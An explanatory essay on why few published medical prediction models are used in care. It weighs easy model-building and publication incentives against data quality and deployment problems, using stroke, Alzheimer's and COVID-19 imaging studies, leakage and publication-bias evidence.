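# Why so few medical AI models are used: poor data, or the ease of producing and publishing weak ones

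## How a medical prediction model is built, and two explanations for why few are used

A medical prediction model is a formula or trained program that takes facts or images about a patient and returns a diagnosis or a risk. Some are short scores that a doctor can add up by hand. Others are neural networks, programs with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which classify scans. Researchers have published a great many models, but few reach patient care. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) screened a random sample of 10,660 medical articles and estimated that about 148,000 articles presenting a new model appeared between 1995 and 2020. Extending the trend to cover 1950 to 2024, they estimated nearly 250,000.

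There are two competing explanations for why so few medical prediction models are used. The low-barrier explanation is that training and publishing a model has become so easy that sound work is hard to find among the weak. The second explanation combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The data explanation is that good, representative, correctly labelled patient data are scarce. The deployment explanation is that the main obstacle comes after training, when a model must fit real patients, staff and routines. These explanations call for quite different remedies. Stricter journals would do little for a hospital whose records are unusable, and even good records would not help much if doctors had no time to act on a model's warnings.

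### A stroke model, stage by stage

The simplest stroke model is built from a table. Each row is a person, and each column is a fact about them, such as age or blood pressure. Another column, called the label, records whether the person later had a stroke. The model is a rule for estimating the label from the other columns.

Filling in the table is slow. *Stroke risk prediction using machine learning* (Chun, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) used data from the China Kadoorie Biobank, which enrolled 512,726 adults in ten areas of China between 2004 and 2008. Staff recorded each person's diet, habits and medical history, took physical measurements and collected blood. The study team then tracked participants until January 2018 through death registries, disease registries and insurance records, and visited the uninsured at home every year. Trained medical staff verified the strokes. Excluding people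 who had already had a stroke left 503,842 people, with 143 columns of risk factors and 43,234 first strokes within nine years.

They then split the people in the table at random, using 85% as a training set to fit the models, 12.75% to compare them, and 2.25% to test the chosen approach. They held people back to check for overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones. With a hundred patients and 143 columns, some column will separate the strokes from the rest by luck, and a model that relies on it will predict very well for those hundred people and poorly for the next hundred.

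Holding people back for testing only works if no information about them reaches the model early. When it does, this is called leakage, and it inflates the model's score. The same person might appear in both the training and test sets, or the data might include a drug that doctors prescribe only after a stroke, which reveals who had one. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University compare training on test data to a teacher "teaching to the test" in their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators.

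Training is the stage most people associate with medical AI, but it mattered least here. Chun and colleagues tried six techniques, all with free software, and compared them by AUC. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had a stroke than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Among men, the best technique, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, scored 0.833, while logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, scored 0.831. Hu, of Monash University, similarly wrote in a 2025 article about patient tables in general that machine learning has clear advantages on images and text, but its gains on tables are inconsistent.

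AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but make nearly every prediction wrong. Models therefore also need to be checked for calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk have a stroke. The Framingham Stroke Risk Profile, an older score from the United States, ranked the Chinese men reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.781, but severely underestimated their risk. Chun and colleagues measured calibration with a statistic that compares predicted and observed strokes across ten groups of rising risk, where lower is better. The statistic for men was 5,541 with the Framingham score and 44 with the decision-tree method. A doctor who used the uncorrected Framingham score to treat everyone above a 10% risk would miss many men whose true risk was above 10%.

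The people in the test set still came from the same ten areas and the same years as everyone else. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of surgical models, points out that a random split like this is internal validation, even where authors call it external. External validation means testing the finished model on patients from a place or time not used to build it, and scores often fall when this is done. In *Prediction models for incident stroke in the community*, Haris, Romer and colleagues (2026) pooled results for a revised Framingham score and found an AUC of 0.714 across all cohorts, but 0.667 after excluding the cohorts used to develop it. The size of the fall is hard to predict from the internal score. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and related complications after abdominal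 surgery, includes one model that dropped from 0.78 to 0.60 and another that dropped only from 0.738 to 0.730.

Reviewers also rate a study's risk of bias, which is how likely its design is to have distorted the reported performance. Haris and colleagues rated it high for 66% of the stroke results. In every case the problem was the statistical analysis, mainly how researchers had handled missing data. For instance, a team that drops everyone without a blood pressure reading is left with the sort of people who see doctors often.

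After a model is published, researchers still need to find out whether patients do better when their doctors have it, because a respectable AUC does not show this. Chun and colleagues flagged men whose nine-year risk of stroke was above 10%, using the decision-tree method together with Cox regression, the traditional statistical technique for such risks. Of the flagged men, 26% had a stroke in that time. Finding out whether treating all of them would do more good than harm requires a trial, or at least a calculation that weighs the benefit of catching a stroke against the harm of a false alarm. Haris and colleagues found 80 stroke models that use routinely available facts. Only 15 had any external validation, fewer than half of the studies reported calibration, and the reviewers found no study of any of the 80 models' effects in practice.

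### Which stages became cheap

Researchers can now download data for practice and for papers. *i2b2-ML* describes a machine-learning module for hospital databases and tests it on MIMIC-IV, which holds the records of 364,627 patients of a Boston hospital. Researchers can use MIMIC-IV free of charge after obtaining credentials and signing an agreement. Open libraries supply the code; *PyHealth 2.0* (2026) covers the whole sequence from data processing to evaluation. For images, a researcher can start from a pretrained network, one already trained on a large collection of pictures, and adjust it to the medical task.

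Automated machine learning removed the need to program. *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning* (Thirunavukarasu, 2023), a tutorial for clinicians, compares 19 platforms, 13 of which require no code. The user uploads labelled images, and the platform divides them, tries many network designs and settings, and returns the version that performs best on the images it held back. By 2026, coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs from plain-language requests, could do the same for almost any table or folder of scans. Hardware is also less of an obstacle. *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports training on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card, from 50 images per class. It cautions that preparing the inputs also takes time, and that a small network does not by itself make a whole clinical workflow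 accessible.

The other stages, such as collecting nine years of follow-up data, take as much time and work as before. External validation requires finding a second hospital, obtaining ethical approval and perhaps consent, and labelling the new cases as carefully as the old. A trial adds months or years to that. Some no-code platforms make testing harder still. Thirunavukarasu notes that some do not let users export their model, accept new images only one at a time, or charge extra for exporting or for processing images in bulk. A clinician can then train a model quickly but have no practical way of testing it on another hospital's patients.

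### The case that low barriers are to blame

The argument starts from this uneven fall in the effort required. A paper needs a dataset, a trained model and a good score, all of which are now easy to get, but the reward for publishing has not shrunk to match. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 2024 study in which researchers who adopted AI published 67% more papers than their peers, received three times the citations and became team leaders four years earlier. Part of that difference may arise because ambitious researchers take up AI first. Checking a paper takes as much work as it always did. Peer reviewers often lack the expertise to judge AI methods, rarely look at the code or data, and have far more papers to review. Because weak work can skip the slow stages that sound work requires, weak papers come to outnumber sound ones.

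Reasonable evidence supports the individual steps. Kapoor and Narayanan have collected flaws in more than 600 papers across 30 scientific fields, though only some of these papers are in medicine. In Arshi and colleagues' sample, 109 articles developed a model by regression, the older statistical approach. Of these, 14 included an external validation and 31 gave any information on calibration. Only 37 presented the final model, so readers of the other 72 could not test it. Arshi and colleagues note that other researchers attribute the surge to easier access to data and tools, and warn that the excess may obscure decent models. In Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), the statisticians Adrian Barnett and Alexander Gibson blame the pressure to publish and the badges that the data-sharing site Kaggle awards for popular uploads.

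Publishing many weak models lowers the share of models in use, but it does not reduce the number of good ones. To explain why good models go unused, the argument must also show that the weak ones make them harder to find. Suppose a hospital team can properly check ten models a year and picks them at random. If 20 exist and half are sound, the team will find about five sound ones. If 400 exist and 20 are sound, it will find about one every two years, although twice as many sound models now exist. This effect depends on the team having no better way to choose. Even a crude rule, such as ignoring every model that nobody has validated elsewhere, would eliminate most of the 400 in an afternoon.

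Research on suicide risk suggests how hard it is to find the good models. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 review, found that over 90% of the models in that field have had no external validation and that many address the same question. Yet the reviewers identified five that predicted well in external validation, and they concluded that the evidence does not support blanket criticism of such models' performance. Finding those five took a systematic review, which is more work than most hospitals will do.

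Older models also pose a problem for the low-barrier explanation. Arshi and colleagues cite a study of 127 models from before 2010, which had a 16% chance of external validation within five years. Models were clearly being left untested before no-code platforms and coding agents existed. A defender of the explanation could reply that the barrier fell earlier than people think, since statistical software already made it easy to run a regression.

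Making models easier to build also has advantages. Engineers who can build medical models are scarce, and they do not always know which problems matter on a ward. Thirunavukarasu argues that automated tools let clinicians, who do know, build models for their own patients, or find out in a cheap pilot study that an idea will not work before anyone spends much money on it. If the tools run on a local computer, clinicians also do not have to send patient data outside the hospital. Models still need to be regulated if doctors are to rely on them. But these advantages suggest that the ease of training is less of a problem than a system that rewards researchers for publishing a paper as soon as the training ends.

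### The case for data and deployment

Thirunavukarasu is enthusiastic about easy tools but holds that good data are more often the limiting factor than code. The Chinese stroke study supports this. Refitting the Framingham score to local data raised its AUC among men by 0.043, from 0.781 to 0.824, while going from logistic regression to the best machine-learning method added 0.002. The study covers one disease and one kind of data, and the choice of method matters more for scans. Still, the improvement here came from data gathered by following half a million Chinese adults for years, which no software can produce.

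Even a large dataset can have problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review of why good test results fail to carry over into practice, lists several. Labels may come from a radiologist's report, a diagnosis code or a tissue sample, and these do not always agree. Records sit in separate institutions behind privacy rules. Gaps in the records are rarely random, because sicker patients have more tests. And if one hospital's scanner is associated with one diagnosis, a model can score well by recognising the scanner. Such a feature is called a shortcut, because it is associated with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. The test images usually come from the same source as the training data, so an internal test will not reveal the problem. Even a careful team under no pressure to publish would face all of these problems.

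The same review supplies one of the better arguments for the deployment explanation. It found documents for 717 of the radiology AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by June 2024. Developers had tested only 33 of these, or 5%, prospectively, on patients who arrived after the study began. Unlike the hasty papers in the low-barrier account, these products had already passed a regulator, yet there was still little evidence of how they perform in ordinary care. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) blames systems whose design conflicts with the practical constraints of clinical work, and argues that each clinical use needs a model made for it.

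The most common predictors in the stroke regression models that Haris and colleagues reviewed are blood pressure, smoking, age and diabetes. A family doctor already knows these and treats the ones that can be treated, so even an accurate risk estimate may not change what the doctor does. To make a difference, the estimate has to arrive during the appointment, with an agreed threshold and a treatment to offer. The weakness in this argument is that hardly anyone has run prospective trials, so it is unclear whether the untested models would fail or work well in use.

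### What would tell them apart

All three explanations predict a literature full of unvalidated models, so counting those models does not help to choose between them. The explanations make different predictions in more specific situations.

Poor data cannot explain weak papers based on a dataset that is large, well documented and open to all. If such papers accumulate anyway, and do so faster as the tools get easier to use, that suggests the cause is low barriers to producing and publishing them. The main test of the data explanation is whether models trained on larger, more varied and better labelled collections stay accurate at new hospitals and begin to be used. If they stay accurate but still do not help patients, the obstacle is at a later stage. The clearest evidence for the deployment explanation would be an accurate model that fails in clinical use, or one that succeeds in one clinic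 and fails in another because the staff and routines differ. All three explanations would have difficulty accounting for a weak model that hospitals adopt widely, since each assumes that better models are more likely to be used.

The causes can also reinforce each other, which will make some results hard to attribute to either one. Anastasio (2026), in *Beyond Algorithms*, describes how restricted access to clinical data leads imaging researchers to use whatever public benchmarks are available, while journals and employers reward new algorithms more readily than better questions. Scarce data thus contribute to the glut of similar papers. Opening up more data also has a drawback. *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices* observes that open datasets make fraud easier to detect but also provide the raw material for mass-produced papers. Arshi and colleagues add that funders' preference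 for novelty may discourage people from evaluating existing models, and hospitals would learn from those evaluations which models to try.

The two causes can be hard to separate even in a single paper. Pappas (2023), in *Why is Machine Learning Trending in Medical Research*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school, describes a study of 34 patients that claimed to detect suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91% accuracy. The neuroscientists Konrad Kording and Tim Verstynen repeated the analysis and found that the team had used selected words and brain regions instead of all the data from each patient. The journal retracted the paper. Kording attributes the absence of machine learning from real-world care to "statistical misuse rather than the limitations of the tool itself", while Pappas attributes the limits to small samples. With several thousand patients,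 the choice of words and regions would probably have changed the result much less, and with sounder statistics, a study of 34 patients would hardly have produced a publishable finding.

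## What larger datasets did for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans

Alzheimer's disease is a good test of whether more data lead to better models, because its datasets have grown a great deal. Treatment is most likely to work early, so research projects have scanned many ageing volunteers to look for the first signs. Many models use scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), whose participants are mostly white, well-educated North Americans. The simplest task for these models is to tell people with Alzheimer's from healthy people. Some patients have mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory or thinking that sometimes leads to Alzheimer's, and a more useful task is to predict which of them will get worse.

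In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) pooled 478 studies from six systematic reviews. Typical sample sizes rose steadily over the years, and the largest datasets grew to include more than a thousand people. Yet larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, especially when predicting which patients with mild impairment would get worse. If a shortage of data were the whole problem, accuracy should have risen with sample size.

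Later studies, however, reported better accuracy on large samples than earlier ones had. This is the finding most favourable to the data explanation, because large, varied collections did eventually support better models, but it does not show that size was the cause. Studies of the same size from different years may also differ in their methods, scan processing and labels, any of which could explain the gain. Newer algorithms are not an obvious explanation, because a 2020 comparison that Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite found that neural networks diagnosed Alzheimer's no better than support vector machines, an older technique.

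Some of the fall in accuracy may be because large studies include a wider mix of patients and scanners, which is closer to ordinary practice and makes the task harder. The small studies' scores could then be correct for the narrow groups they tested. But there is good evidence that many small studies overstate how well their models work even on their own kind of patient.

### How chance favours small studies

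Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 70% of all patients. If a team tests it on 50 patients, the measured accuracy will typically differ from the true accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points. This is the standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50). Now suppose 20 teams work independently, each testing a model with the same 70% true accuracy on its own 50 patients. The best of their 20 scores will average about 82%, which is about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. With 1,000 test patients per team, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the best score averages about 73%.

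If journals publish only the best attempt at each study size, readers will see 82% from a small study and 73% from a large one, even though the models are equally good and no team has made a mistake. Real attempts are less independent than this. If one team tries 20 versions of a model on the same 50 patients, the scores will rise and fall together, so picking the best will inflate the result less. But a team can easily try far more than 20 versions.

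Readers could allow for chance if papers gave a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true accuracy. For 50 patients, it would extend about 13 points either side of the score. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires these intervals from companies seeking approval for AI devices. Research papers often lack them. André and colleagues compared ways of calculating the intervals on 24 imaging tasks, and found that a reliable interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and the performance measure. An interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many patients.

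Experiments with real scans show the same effect. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) drew samples of various sizes from a single dataset and concluded that small test sets may explain many of the very high accuracies in the literature. *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* describes an experiment of this kind on depression, in which accuracies ranged from 51% to 79% with test sets of 100 people and from 35% to 95% with test sets of 20. Both ranges centre on 65%, and the second is about twice as wide, roughly as the square-root rule predicts. A harder mix of patients cannot explain this pattern, because the researchers drew the large and small samples at random from the same data.

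### Publication bias in reported accuracy

Chance alone would make the results of small studies too low as often as too high. It raises the published average only when combined with publication bias, the tendency of researchers to submit, and journals to accept, the more impressive results. There is evidence of this bias for several conditions besides Alzheimer's. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* found that accuracy fell as sample size rose, with a correlation of −0.41 across studies of established schizophrenia and −0.59 across studies of first psychotic episodes, after excluding one outlier. It also includes a funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its size. Without publication bias, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average, but the scatter in this plot was lopsided.

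Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in models that detect dementia from speech recordings (*Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*). They gathered 77 studies from three earlier reviews and analysed 59 models. Reported accuracy fell by 4 percentage points for each unit increase in the logarithm of sample size. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a study ten times larger reported accuracy about 9 points lower. The decline was similar for Alzheimer's and for milder kinds of impairment. They blame publication bias combined with overfitting, which is more likely with small datasets.

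One of these researchers later tried, with two others, to work backwards from published scores to the true ones. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, treat the accuracy a team obtains with a sample of n people as

accuracy = A + αn^β + ζ/√n + chance error.

A is the accuracy that unlimited data would give. The second term is negative and shrinks as n grows, because models improve with more data. The third is the amount overfitting adds to the reported accuracy, which also shrinks with n, as does the spread of the chance error. In the model, a team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds some threshold. Saidi and colleagues fitted all these quantities to the published scores. In simulations where they knew the true curve, the method recovered it closely.

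For brain scan studies comparing Alzheimer's patients with healthy people, the method estimated a limit of 88% (95% confidence interval 84% to 96%). Many individual studies reported results above the corrected curve. A later study with 85,721 samples reported 91%, which is within the interval. The method also passed this check for schizophrenia, where the estimated limit was 73% and a study of 1,100 people reported 80%, just inside the interval. It failed for autism, where the estimated limit was 87% (interval 80% to 93%) but a study of 1,026 people reached only 75%. Saidi and colleagues suggest that this study's model had room to improve. Alternatively, the correction may have removed too little of the bias. The method also assumes that the task stays equally hard as samples grow, so if large studies include more difficult patients, its estimate of publication bias will include some of the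 effect of that difficulty.

### Leakage from one brain scan to another

Leakage from the test data can also inflate a team's score. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) surveyed 22 papers that had documented errors in 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. Some of the errors are elementary, such as having no separate test set. Others are easier to miss, such as using the whole dataset to choose which measurements the model will see, and only then setting some patients aside for testing. One autism study left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than diagnosing patients in a clinic.

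The survey does not show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that had already found problems. Some reviews in the longer list they keep at Princeton University give rates, which vary widely. One review found leakage in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry studies, another in 39 of 50 radiology studies, and another in 18 of 122 neuroimaging studies.

Brain scans make it especially easy to leak test data into training. A scan is a stack of slices, and many networks look at one slice at a time, so each person supplies many images. If a researcher shuffles all the slices before dividing them, slices of the same brain end up in both the training and test sets. The network can then learn to recognise a person from the scanner's noise or the position of the head and repeat that person's diagnosis. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* lists several Alzheimer's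 studies that split their data this way, including one with 56 people that reported 98% accuracy. Splitting by slice also makes it harder to see how small such a study is, because a few dozen people can supply thousands of images.

Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies and describe one that split the same dataset both ways. Accuracy was 94% when the researchers split by slice and 66% when they kept each person's slices together. The 27 studies with a low risk of leakage reported accuracies from 66% to 90%, averaging 78.5%. The 11 with unclear methods averaged 91.3%, and the six at high risk reported 95% to 99%. Young and colleagues put the accuracy of ordinary clinical assessment at 70–85%, so the high-risk studies appeared to offer a great advance, unlike the low-risk ones.

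This gives a reason why weak models would make sound ones harder to find, which the low-barrier explanation depends on. A hospital that ranked these 44 studies by accuracy would put the least trustworthy at the top. Excluding every model without external validation would remove all six high-risk studies, but also 22 of the 27 low-risk ones.

Practice seems to be improving, though the evidence is thin. Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the first figure is two out of only three studies. The share of studies with external validation stayed at 15–20% throughout. New work also still builds on studies that split their data by slice. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention*, a paper from October 2026, tabulates earlier models, and every one that sorts scans into four stages of Alzheimer's split the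 data this way, with no stated safeguard against leakage. *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection*, also from 2026, describes accuracies of 99–100% as suspected cases of leakage, including some on scans downloaded from Kaggle.

Even a correct split between training and test data gives less protection once many teams have used the same test data, because researchers keep changes that happen to raise the score. Voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease are a likely example. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, 17 of 44 voice studies used the same family of public recordings. The median accuracy was 95%, four studies reported 100%, and the reviewers judged 43 of the 44 to be at high risk of bias.

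### Eight contests on Kaggle

Contests avoid many of these problems. Kaggle runs competitions in which the organisers withhold the final test labels, which prevents teams from training on them. Weak entries get scores too, so unimpressive results are not lost. The prizes can attract serious effort. In an essay for the OECD, Varoquaux and Cheplygina mention a lung cancer contest with a $1 million prize.

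For their 2022 paper, Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical imaging contests, five on detecting or diagnosing disease and three on segmentation, which means outlining a structure in an image. Each contest had two test sets. Teams could see their scores on the public set and adjust their models as they worked, but scores on the private set determined the final ranking. The researchers measured evaluation noise from the differences between each entry's public and private scores. If every entry scored three points lower on the private set, the private images might simply be harder, or all the teams might have overfitted to the public set. If some entries gained three points and others lost three, a one-point lead would mean very little.

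They compared this noise with the winner gap, the difference in score between the best entry and one at the edge of the top 10%. The noise was larger than the winner gap in five contests, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding inside the skull. In a sixth, on outlining air trapped around the lung, scores dropped from the public to the private set by more than the winner gap, a sign of overfitting. So the top entries' gains brought no real improvement on new data in six of the eight contests, all except those on COVID-19 abnormalities and on outlining nerves. Test size may be part of the reason, since slides by Varoquaux list about 5,500 test cases for the nerve contest and 120 for the schizophrenia contest.

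The best tenth of the models in those six contests were practically interchangeable, though they may still have been good. When many well-motivated teams reach about the same score, the task probably doesn't need a cleverer algorithm. The limit may be the number of scans, the quality of the labels or how much a scan can reveal about the disease. The first two fit the explanation that poor data is the problem. The contests also support the explanation that weak models are easy to produce and publish, because they suggest that a small improvement reported on a benchmark may be noise.

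### Small wins over earlier models

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis, and found that more than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods. The typical improvement was one percentage point of accuracy for classification, where a model assigns each image to a category such as healthy or diseased, and 0.01 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap for segmentation. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the improvement was statistically significant.

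The median test set in classification papers had 500 images, so a lead of one percentage point is five images. Suppose the old and new models disagree on 50 of the 500, with only one of them right each time. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the new model's lead will typically vary by about seven images in either direction, so a lead of five is quite ordinary. With 4,000 images and the same rate of disagreement, a one-point lead is 40 images and the typical variation is 20, so luck is a much less likely explanation. Christodoulou and colleagues reached a similar figure by simulation, estimating that supporting a one-point lead takes a test set at least eight times the usual 500 images.

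For each paper, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the new method was no better than the runner-up. It exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. The evidence in those papers fell short of a common standard, though their claims were not necessarily false. The probability exceeded 30% in 58% of classification papers, so most of them missed that standard by a wide margin. The main uncertainty is how often the competing models were right on the same images. The papers rarely report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other datasets. Their conclusions held when they used higher and lower values.

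These estimates treat each model as fixed. In practice, training starts from random numbers, so training the same method twice gives two slightly different models. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) added a variation of one percentage point between training runs. A one-point lead then became unreliable however large the test set, and a convincing claim required a lead of more than three points. They took the size of the variation from datasets of only a few hundred cases and expect it to be smaller on larger datasets.

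MICCAI accepts about 30% of submissions, so these papers had passed a fairly selective review. The low-barrier explanation therefore fits them better if it blames what journals and conferences reward than if it blames newcomers with no-code tools, since a paper can get through selective review with a one-point lead and no significance test. A shortage of data is still part of the problem, because 4,000 correctly labelled test images are hard to collect. But few teams ran a significance test, which takes very little work on images they already have.

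### How small medical datasets still are

Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a list of sixteen "large" public medical imaging datasets that range from 267 to 65,000 people. The datasets behind progress in recognising ordinary photographs can contain millions of images. Medical datasets have remained much smaller. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 contest tasks from 2018 to 2023 and found a median of 288 training cases and 102 test cases, typically from a single centre. An Alzheimer's study with a thousand participants is therefore large for medical imaging but small compared with photograph datasets. The comparison is inexact, because photographs fall into many very different categories, while a diagnostic model usually has to separate two or three groups of similar-looking scans.

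The Alzheimer's studies are therefore evidence that more data is not enough, at least when datasets grow from dozens of participants to about a thousand. They provide much less evidence about what a hundredfold increase would do, especially for predicting which patients with mild impairment will get worse. The study with 85,721 samples addressed the easier task of telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and its 91% accuracy was below that claimed in many much smaller studies.

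Larger datasets also leave more patients for testing, which brings reported scores closer to the truth, as Varoquaux and Cheplygina note in their OECD essay. In the worked example, reported accuracy would fall from 82% to 73% because the estimate had improved, with no change in the models. But larger datasets can be of lower quality. Teams often label very large collections automatically from doctors' written reports, and a program that searches for the word "pneumonia" may mark an X-ray as diseased because the report says "no history of pneumonia". More scans of the same kinds of people would not help much either. Of the 44 Alzheimer's studies that Young and colleagues reviewed, 30 used ADNI, so there is little evidence on how well such models work for people unlike its volunteers.

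The availability of data also influences which diseases researchers study. Lung scans are widely available through contests, whereas Varoquaux and Cheplygina knew of only one contest on mammograms. In the AI literature, the share of cancer papers about the lung rose markedly in 2016, around the time Kaggle published its lung contests, while the share about the breast stayed fairly constant. Neither share changed much in general cancer medicine. Varoquaux and Cheplygina suspect that the contests contributed to the rise, which would mean that researchers were responding more to the supply of data than to any change in medical need.

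## The COVID-19 models of 2020 and 2021

When COVID-19 appeared, the standard test was PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. PCR tests were slow and in short supply, but most hospitals had an X-ray machine, so researchers wanted models that could diagnose the disease from images, even though almost no images of it existed. By October 2020, more than 300 papers had described machine-learning models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans, which combine many X-rays into a three-dimensional picture.

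### How the first models were made

Many of the images came from the internet. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (2020) describes a public collection that held 123 frontal chest X-rays on 25 March 2020, about 100 of them from COVID-19 patients. Cohen, Morrison and Dao copied images from websites where doctors share cases and extracted others from journal article PDFs. Using pictures that were already public avoided breaching patients' confidentiality.

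A team could quickly turn such a collection into a paper. *COVIDX-Net* (Hemdan, Shouman and Karar, 2020), a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), quotes case counts from 18 March and appeared before the end of that month. Hemdan and colleagues used 50 X-rays, half from COVID-19 patients. They trained seven standard networks on 40 images and tested them on the other ten. Training took between 6 and 44 minutes per network on a consumer graphics card. The two best networks classified nine of the ten test images correctly, and the worst classified five, which is no better than guessing. A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, even before accounting for the selection of the best of seven networks. Hemdan and colleagues recommended the two best networks for computer-aided diagnosis, though they called clinical studies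 the next milestone.

Other teams built larger datasets from overlapping sources. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) combined 134 X-rays from Cohen and colleagues' collection with 60 from 43 journal articles and 32 from Radiopaedia, a site for sharing cases. *Extracting possibly representative COVID-19 Biomarkers from X-Ray images with Deep Learning approach* (2020) describes a set of 455 images from Cohen's collection, Radiopaedia and two radiological societies. Cohen and colleagues had already taken images from Radiopaedia and one of those societies, so merging these datasets risked including the same image twice.

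### A review that found no usable model

For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for every paper from January to early October 2020 that presented a new COVID-19 model based on chest images. They found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant. After reading the full texts and excluding papers too poorly documented to reproduce, they kept 61 in their preprint and 62 in the published version. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

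Poor documentation eliminated most of the papers. Among the rejected papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), 61% did not properly explain how the team had chosen its final model, so readers cannot tell how many others the team tried. The screening was strict. It ignored details that appeared only in a team's online code, and it excluded several papers from leading journals. Roberts and colleagues stress that exclusion was not a judgement on a model's quality.

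The papers that passed had serious problems too. Of the 61 in the preprint, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. Only 13 reported external validation, and one of those teams had unknowingly tested its model on its training data. Private hospital data had better labels than the public collections, because most teams using it had confirmed the diagnosis with a PCR or antibody test. For many of the public images, nobody could check whether the patient had COVID-19.

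*On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, a 2021 review, gives a less severe picture, rating 12 of 463 papers as highly mature. One of the 12 combined CT scans with clinical information from 18 sites, used PCR results as labels and reached an AUC of 0.92 on 279 test patients. It had only about 900 patients in total, which suggests that a team could do respectable work on COVID-19 without a huge dataset if it collected patient data carefully.

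### Children as controls, and datasets inside datasets

To learn to recognise COVID-19, a network also needs images of people without it. Sixteen of the 61 papers took these from a collection of pneumonia X-rays, often without mentioning that the patients were between one and five years old. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a network could score very well by telling children from adults, without being able to recognise the disease. Someone had also posted the children's X-rays on Kaggle, and many researchers who got them there credited the wrong source, which made the patients' ages easier to miss.

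Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and released under a new name. The makers of one such dataset combined three collections without realising that one of them already contained another. A researcher who trains a model on one of these datasets and tests it on a second may believe that the images come from different hospitals when some of them are identical. This is a form of leakage, and even a careful researcher can miss it if nobody has recorded where the images came from.

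Images from journal articles also skew towards severe or unusual cases, because doctors tend to publish those. Very ill patients often cannot stand, so staff X-ray them from the front instead of from behind, and a network may learn to recognise the angle instead of the illness. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images. A network could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

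### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Researchers knew about the danger of shortcuts before the pandemic. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A standard neural network trained to detect pneumonia on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

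Much of the higher score came from a difference between the two hospitals. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ignored the images and gave every Mount Sinai patient the higher risk had an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. It could identify the hospital from the small metal markers that technicians use to show left and right, but also from most other parts of the image.

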